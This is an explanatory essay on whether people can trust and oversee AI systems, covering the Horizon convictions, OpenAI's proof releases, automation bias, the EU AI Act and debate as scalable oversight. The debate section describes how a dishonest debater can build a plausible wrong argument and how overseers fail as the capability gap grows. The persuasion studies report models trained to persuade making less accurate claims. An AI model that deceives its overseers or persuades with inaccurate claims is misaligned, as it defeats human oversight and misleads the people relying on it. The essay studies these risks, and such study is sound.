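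Independent colleagues are the hardest support to replace. Two copies of one model have the same training and parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a second run agrees with the first 96 per cent of the time when the first is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then raises the probability that the answer is right from 80 to only 83 per cent. Agreement between two independent experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time would raise it to 94 per cent.

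Asking another company's model helps, but its answer may not be very independent. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched only a third of the time. The most accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

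### Whether to replace one's own judgement

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that an AI system can be an epistemic authority, a source that people have reason to believe because it is much better placed than they are to know about a subject. He bases this on the role the system plays, since people know less than it does, cannot follow its reasoning and defer to it, much as they do with human authorities. Goldman, by contrast, requires an authority to have beliefs and to be able to give reasons for them, and it is doubtful that a language model believes anything.

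In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) finds it so plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities that he takes it as a reason to reject theories that require an authority to have beliefs. For a patient who wants her scan read correctly, it probably doesn't matter whether the reader has beliefs. Whether the reader can give reasons matters more, because reasons let other people catch mistakes.

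If a system is an authority, its users have to decide what to do with their own opinions. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons, not be weighed against them. Lange calls the same view about computers "AI preemptionism". The main argument for it rests on track records. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 95 per cent of cases correctly and a doctor 70 per cent, that each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the system will be right 89 per cent of the time. If the doctor follows her own opinion in half of these disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy will be 82.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if she always defers.

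Lange has three main objections. An authority may lack information the user has, and a system's impressive record can lead people to assume it has already taken everything into account. A system also shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn people about a human expert, so those who get most of their information through it may not notice when it misleads them. Finally, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons to accept an opaque answer gets no new reasons, so she has nothing to build on in the next case.

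He proposes that people treat an AI system's answer as a weighty reason alongside their own. In practice they should defer to a reliable system unless one of these exceptions applies:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

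Defenders of preemption could accept much of this list, since they would not treat a system as an authority outside its field or after repeated errors. The disagreement is over the last exception. The calculation above assumed that the doctor overruled the system at random, but she has good reason to overrule it if she knows that her patient has been taking someone else's tablets and the system lacks that information. She is also more likely to ask about tablets if she still works out her own diagnosis, which seems to me a practical point in Lange's favour.

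Lange's rule is much harder for patients to follow when the expert is a computer. They seldom know where a system has been validated, and because it is opaque, they can't see what it took into account. Lange concedes that his view is demanding in practice.

### The Horizon convictions

A British scandal shows what can happen when institutions defer to a computer and the people it harms cannot check it. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, began to find shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office held them responsible, and many paid the money out of their own savings. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon data.

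The law made it hard for subpostmasters to defend themselves when they were accused on the evidence of Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement because it seemed impractical, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants then had to find such evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that the system was to blame. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

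A computer can be right nearly all the time and still produce many false accusations. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, and the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. About 62 subpostmasters a year would wrongly appear to have lost or stolen money. Since few subpostmasters steal, a court would need to know how often the software made such errors before it could judge how likely a shortfall was to mean theft.

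Computer Weekly reported the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, but the Post Office defended its Horizon system for another decade. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the convictions, and Scotland passed a similar act, but neither covered everyone. The benefits department was still reviewing about 100 of its own prosecutions in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

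In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work properly. It wanted to leave out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The rule is hard to replace because almost every prosecution now includes some computer record, and few courts have time to examine every one.

A proposed US federal rule would require machine-generated evidence to meet the standards for expert testimony when no human expert presents it. It would exempt simple instruments such as thermometers. Critics objected that the rule might also cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage, and that poorer litigants could not afford the specialists they would need. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee in charge sent the proposal back for more work in June 2026.

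Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and engineers could read its code. It was opaque to subpostmasters mainly because others kept the records from them. With a neural network, a defendant could obtain every number in the system and still not learn why it produced a particular result. Records of how the network had performed on similar cases would be more useful.

An American appeals court recently relied on records of this kind when it admitted DNA evidence from a program called TrueAllele. *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the case. A state laboratory could not determine whether a man's DNA was on a gun, but the program calculated that the DNA mixture was 11.5 trillion times more likely if he had contributed to it. The court noted 42 validation studies, eight of them peer reviewed, and similar results from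 five unaffiliated programs. It refused to give the defence access to the source code.

The agreement of the five other programs is better evidence than five more runs of TrueAllele would have been. But the defence also needed to know whether the studies covered mixtures as difficult as this one. The court could have let the defence test TrueAllele on such mixtures without making the code public.

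British police are about to rely on AI at an earlier stage. The government plans to use it nationwide by 2027 to help sort and summarise evidence in investigations that can involve more than four million documents. In Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, the criminal lawyer Rebecca Smart warns of a "computer says no" culture in which people treat flawed results as beyond challenge. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of an email that looks innocuous unless it is read in the wider context of the case. If the software ranks that email as irrelevant and no officer reads it, the defence may never learn that it exists.

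### Mathematicians as laypeople

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so a specialist can check it without trusting whoever wrote it. That should make mathematics one of the safest fields in which to rely on a computer. But specialists can check only what they have the time and ability to read. Within a year, OpenAI went from making claims that one person could correct to producing more proofs than the whole profession could quickly check.

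In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed.

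The following May, OpenAI had a real result when one of its models disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Other mathematicians could therefore rely on named colleagues who had understood the argument. OpenAI published ten more results in August.

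On 6 October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking them all would take one person about 28 years. The work would need many people, since the manuscripts range from number theory to theoretical computer science.

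Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found these problems in an internal audit, and that a company representative said about half the results had been published without full verification. Three withdrawals out of 722 therefore don't show that the error rate is low, because people had not carefully checked all the papers.

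A computer has checked some of the AI's proofs. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Mathematicians still have to judge whether such a result is new and whether it matters.

The manuscripts include claimed proofs of some famous conjectures, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the mathematical community had not confirmed these claims, and that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed them. Major results usually take months or years to review.

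Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, which it called "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot follow the proof has no good way to tell which of OpenAI's two models is wrong.

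An unreadable proof may still be correct, as the moves in Thompson's table were. But Berliner and Day could see that they had failed to win. A sign error in a long proof causes no visible failure like a lost game or a crashed aircraft, and other mathematicians may build on the result for years.

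## Whether people can check a computer that knows more than they do

Hospitals, courts and governments often respond to worries about AI by giving a person the power to overrule the computer. This helps only if the person notices when the computer is wrong. She may have to notice after months in which it was nearly always right, and on questions it answers better than she does.

### The ironies of automation

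Engineers met this problem in factories and power stations long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) looked at plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches it. Designers often regard operators as slow and unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to handle the rare, difficult cases without the routine work that taught him how.

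Bainbridge starts with manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. An operator who has only watched the machine for years may be a beginner again. When he has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so he needs to be more skilled than average.

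An operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. In an emergency, someone who has been watching a screen has to act without that preparation.

Even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Alarms can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Some managers make operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

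Bainbridge's most serious objection, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," applies even to an alert and practised operator. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than he does, and then asked him to check that it makes them correctly. He cannot repeat its calculations in time, so he can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

She added that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted computers to work by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if this made them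 less efficient. This idea is similar to Michie and Johnston's "human window".

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally stops pilots from stalling it. The captain was on a rest break. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

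The speed readings recovered within about a minute of the tubes becoming blocked, and the aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the crew had held it level. The three pilots had more than 20,000 flying hours between them. But autopilots do nearly all the flying at that height, and French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand there or to deal with unreliable speed readings.

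The warnings made things worse. The stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The measured speed then fell so low that the computer treated it as invalid and stopped the alarm. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading became valid again and the alarm came back.

The crash fits Bainbridge's argument closely, but it does not show that automation makes flying more dangerous. The death rate fell throughout the decades when airlines automated their cockpits. The investigators recommended that pilots regularly practice flying by hand at high altitude and recovering from stalls, but did not ask airlines to automate less.

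### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence on whether the same thing happens to people who work with AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on some days and off others, so Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues could see how well doctors did without it once they had become used to it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

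In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate on days without AI was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, other things also changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seen a different mix of patients. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the clinics with the best records declined most, which may partly be chance, since an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more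 ordinary one.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is a rougher measure than confirmed adenomas.

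| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse without it afterwards, although some of the inexperienced doctors performed only a few examinations in the last phase.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI has gone. I find this more plausible than the idea that doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience lost the ability to recognise an adenoma within three months. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able, and a hospital might be able to reverse the effect. Neither study can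 show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start, which was Bainbridge's main worry about later generations.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked volunteers to monitor a simulated cockpit and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Those volunteers missed events that the aid failed to point out. They also followed its advice when their training and completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

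Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice, but not always enough. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". It also cites a study in which laypeople were more likely than experienced doctors to follow wrong advice about skin conditions.

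People can also be too ready to overrule a computer. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a thesis on when people obey digital systems, describes a 2011 Kentucky law that made judges consult a risk score before deciding whom to hold until trial. If the judges had followed the system, they would have released 90 per cent of defendants without requiring money, but they did so in fewer than a third of cases. They were also more likely to overrule the system and set harsher conditions for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

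On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw his early-warning system report five American missiles and rate the alert as highly reliable. He correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. A satellite had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. But Petrov later called his decision a 50-50 guess, and a warning system that depends on officers guessing correctly is not safe.

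A good overseer needs to tell right answers from wrong ones, and being sceptical is not enough. Suppose a system makes 200 decisions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer catches half of the mistakes but also overturns 1 per cent of the correct decisions. She corrects one of the two mistakes but adds about two new ones, leaving about three. If the system got 10 per cent of its decisions wrong, the same reviewer would cut 20 mistakes to about 12. As a system improves, its overseer has to become more accurate too, or she will start to add more mistakes than she corrects.

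### Laws that rely on an overseer

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some banned fully automated decisions, while others required officials to keep their discretion or to play a meaningful part in decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because a government could defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who approved its decisions. That official might also get the blame for the system's mistakes instead of the people who chose it.

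Green wanted to keep people involved in these decisions. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. This would be demanding for a small council that wants to buy some software, but it puts the burden of proof on the agency that expects the oversight to work. The experiments could also be simple. For example, the agency could give its staff past cases with known mistakes and count how many they catch.

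The European Union's AI Act also relies on human overseers. Article 14 covers systems classed as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

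A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. According to the text reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But national or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. This exception covers many of the cases where a mistaken identification would do the most harm.

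The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 partly answers Green's criticism by making designers responsible for giving overseers the means to do their job. But how a company's compliance could be shown is less clear. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer understands a system well enough. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, because people can know about a system's weakness and still defer to the system.

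### When the computer shows its reasoning

Many AI systems now display a chain of reasoning before they answer. A user who can follow it might find a mistake. But people may treat the reasoning as a sign of competence, whatever it contains.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience, decided whether to hire, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a brief or long version of the AI's reasoning. In the second half of the experiment, participants also had a rating of the candidate's personality, which mattered more than either of the other ratings. They knew that the AI did not have it.

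| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, without the extra rating | Agreed with the AI, with the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% |

In the first half, the extra agreement was harmless, because the AI was usually a better judge than the participants. In the second half, it reduced the benefit of the personality rating, which made participants' decisions 18.2 percentage points more accurate if they saw no reasoning, but only 15 points more accurate if they saw the long version.

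Participants had made up their own minds first, so they were not just avoiding the effort of deciding. Lange worried about this situation, in which a user has information the system lacks. The effect was modest, though, and the hiring decisions came from a formula. A real manager might trust her own impression of a candidate more than a number on a screen.

Explanations can also affect trust indirectly. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who checked AI answers with an AI-written explanation accepted more of them than people who had only the source document. They trusted the explanation no more than the document, but they trusted the AI more. A review of experiments in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they give the answer little support. Lack and colleagues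 also cite a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to verify it.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examined what happens when a computer also has to argue against itself. The study gave high school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each of five groups, with about 25 people per group, saw something different alongside the answers. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the study's totals.

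| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and slightly more wrong ones. Only arguments on both sides clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. But overall accuracy was the same in these two groups, and with so few people, a difference between 47 and 53 per cent could easily be due to chance. Even with the best help available, people were right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

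Lack and colleagues conclude that people should stop asking AI systems to justify their answers. They compare AI to drugs, which doctors prescribe based on clinical trials, often without knowing exactly how the drugs work. This is good advice for choosing a system, but it is less useful to someone who already has an answer, because a trial can show that the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

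A system could also withhold advice when its confidence is low. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found that people who considered themselves experts in personal finance took more of an AI's advice if it sometimes abstained, while other people tended to take less. A system that abstains would therefore have to work for both groups.

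### Two systems argue and a person decides

Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. One of the most studied is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Two AI systems give different answers to the same question.
2. They take turns to support their own answer and point out mistakes in the other's.
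3. A judge, who knows less than either of them, decides who won.
4. During training, the winner gets a reward, so both systems get better at winning.

The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Suppose that two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one. The first system claims a total of £5 million, and the judge asks it for the total of each half of the pile. If £5 million is wrong, at least one of these totals must be wrong. The second system picks a half with a wrong total, and the first has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single invoice, which the judge can read.

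Irving and colleagues showed that, in an idealised mathematical model, a judge can settle much harder problems this way than by checking one side's argument. Goldman's novice, however, could not make the two experts narrow their dispute to a point he could check.

The best-known test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024). Two language models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

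These judges were not allowed to read the story, but they could have understood it, and the verified quotations gave them solid facts. A citizen who asks about a reactor design may not understand the relevant passage even when she sees it. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks, again with weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone.

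Results since then have been mixed. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about Covid-19. Those who heard two AI systems debate were about 10 per cent more accurate than those who heard only one. People who already held mainstream views improved much more than those who started out sceptical.

Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well oversight would work as the gap in ability grew. They measured the gap in Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. With a gap of 400 points, at which the weaker chess player would expect to score about one point in eleven games, oversight through debate succeeded about 52 per cent of the time. That was much better than in the other games they tried, but still too low to rely on where a failure would be dangerous.

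Debate also has a theoretical weakness because the honest system has to know where the mistake is, such as which half of the pile of invoices contains it. In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and colleagues found in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build a long argument in which every step looked plausible. The honest debater knew the argument was wrong somewhere but could not find the error. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version of debate meant to prevent this. One system breaks its claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that the honest system can win without vastly more computing power, but only if the answer does not depend on tiny differences in these estimates. Many real questions may not meet that condition.

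### Systems that persuade better than people

Debate depends on persuasion, which AI has become very good at. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was better than champion debaters at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

An AI system can argue persuasively for a false claim as well as a true one. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to AI models about political issues. Changes to the models' training made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

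Khan and colleagues had found the opposite, that persuasive debaters led judges towards the truth. The results probably differ mainly because Khan's debaters faced an opponent. People who talk to one chatbot hear only one side, and nobody points out invented figures. In Khan's experiment, an equally skilled debater answered false claims, and a program checked the quotations. The 2026 result is therefore a strong reason not to let a layperson face a single persuasive system alone, but a weaker reason to reject debate.

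Debate still has two difficulties. It is fair only if both systems are equally good, and a layperson would struggle to tell whether they are. The systems may also share a mistake that neither points out, especially if they come from the same company. A city using debate to compare two plans for its water supply would be wise to choose systems from rival companies and let opponents of both plans question them.

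### Proofs that a small program can check

A judge in a debate can always be fooled. With machine-checked proof, a computer does most of the judge's work. Someone writes a mathematical claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which OpenAI used for some of the proofs among its 722 manuscripts. A small program called a kernel then accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Specialists can read the kernel, and several people have written independent versions of it.

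It then no longer matters whether whoever wrote the proof was clever, confused or dishonest. An AI system can try a million wrong proofs, and the kernel will reject every one. This is one of the few cases in which a simple checker can check the work of a much more capable system without people needing to trust that system.

Computers have already helped verify a proof that human referees could not fully check. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack oranges. The proof relied on large computer calculations, and after several years the referees could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to rewrite the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, which the team finished in 2014.

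The kernel does not check whether the theorem states what its author meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when working with whole numbers that start at zero, because there are no negative numbers in that system. Lean also defines a number divided by zero as zero. Both conventions are harmless to people who know about them, but an author who overlooks them may state a theorem that is easier to prove than the intended one. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This is far less work than reading the proof, which may be thousands of times longer.

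Programmers use the same approach for software. In 1998 Paris opened a driverless metro line whose safety software came with machine-checked proofs. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. Such proofs are expensive, but AI is making them cheaper to write, so more of the code in trains, pacemakers and banks could have them.

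Few public questions can be settled by proof, because most depend on facts about the world. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a certain load if the steel is as strong as she assumes, but she cannot prove that the supplier delivered that steel. A specification can also be wrong. Boeing's MCAS software worked as designed on both of the 737 MAX flights that crashed, so proving that it matched its design would not have prevented the crashes.

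For other questions, people don't agree on what would have to be proved. A town deciding whether to close its maternity ward can ask how many more minutes it would take to reach the next one. But it cannot define a fair decision in a way that everyone accepts, because most of the argument is about what would be fair.

Proof can still settle smaller questions inside a public dispute. In principle, Fujitsu could have tried to prove that Horizon never lost or duplicated a transaction, and a failed attempt might have revealed the faults before anyone went to prison. But a proof would have covered only the software, and a court would have learned nothing from it about the Fujitsu staff who could change a branch's accounts remotely.

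## Who can switch off a computer expert, and what is lost when people can no longer refuse

Although a computer does not strike for higher pay, people can lose its services if it breaks down, its supplier stops providing it, or a government forbids its use. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, supervisors took their places. In Britain in 2023, the controllers were at work, but the computer that prepared their flight information had failed, and nobody could do its job fast enough.

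### How one flight plan stopped two computers

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, an airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris across British airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how this plan, which followed all the rules, brought much of the country's air traffic to a halt.

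Controllers need to know which part of each route lies in British airspace, and a computer works this out for them. Flight plans identify points along the route by short codes, some of which belong to more than one place. The flight was due to pass both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France, which share the code DVL.

1. The airline's plan listed Devil's Lake but not Deauville. Eurocontrol, the body that distributes flight plans in Europe, added Deauville and other points before sending the plan on.
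2. The British software found where the flight would enter British airspace and then searched for where it would leave. It accepted only points that also appeared in the airline's original plan, so it rejected the first two candidates.
3. The next candidate was Deauville. The software found DVL in the original plan and accepted it, although there the code meant Devil's Lake.
4. According to this result, the flight would leave British airspace long before entering it. The main system disconnected itself so that it would not send controllers false data.
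5. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination.

Staff now had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so. Controllers could still use stored flight data for the next four hours, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and speeds. NATS, the company that runs the service, therefore restricted flights to a number controllers could handle safely. By one o'clock it was allowing only 30 an hour, with a few exceptions.

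The repair took nearly six hours. An engineer on site restarted the software, but this did not fix the problem. The specialist for the system was on call at home and reached the control centre more than three hours after the failure. Restarting the equipment did not help either, because another computer sent the same flight plan again each time the system reconnected. Staff contacted the manufacturer only after four hours, and its engineers say they found the solution within 30 minutes. These engineers were as hard to replace as the maintenance workers in Crozier's tobacco factories, though they had no wish to exploit their position.

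The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them and delayed another 95,000 by over three hours. Some passengers did not finish their journeys until the following weekend. The review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million but found no safety incidents caused by the failure.

NATS had asked for software that could cope with duplicate codes, but the manufacturer missed that requirement. The original 2018 version would still have set the faulty result aside for staff and carried on working. The manufacturer left out that check in a 2021 rewrite, and NATS had not known the check existed. The regulator audited neither version because it did not expect them to create a serious safety risk. It was right about safety, but nobody had paid the same attention to keeping the service running.

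### When a government or a supplier withdraws a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier as the most capable model it had made generally available. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

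A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that restrict the use of Fable 5 for hacking. It said it had seen the method reveal only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the risk, and few of its customers could have checked its account.

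The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and users regained access the next day. Until then, they could use Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, or other companies' models. Someone who wanted help with an email probably lost very little, but a company that had built a product around Fable 5 would have had to rebuild and retest it with a weaker model, without knowing how long the ban would last.

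Suppliers can also withdraw a model themselves. Cursor, a program that helps developers write software, uses models from several AI companies. After Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

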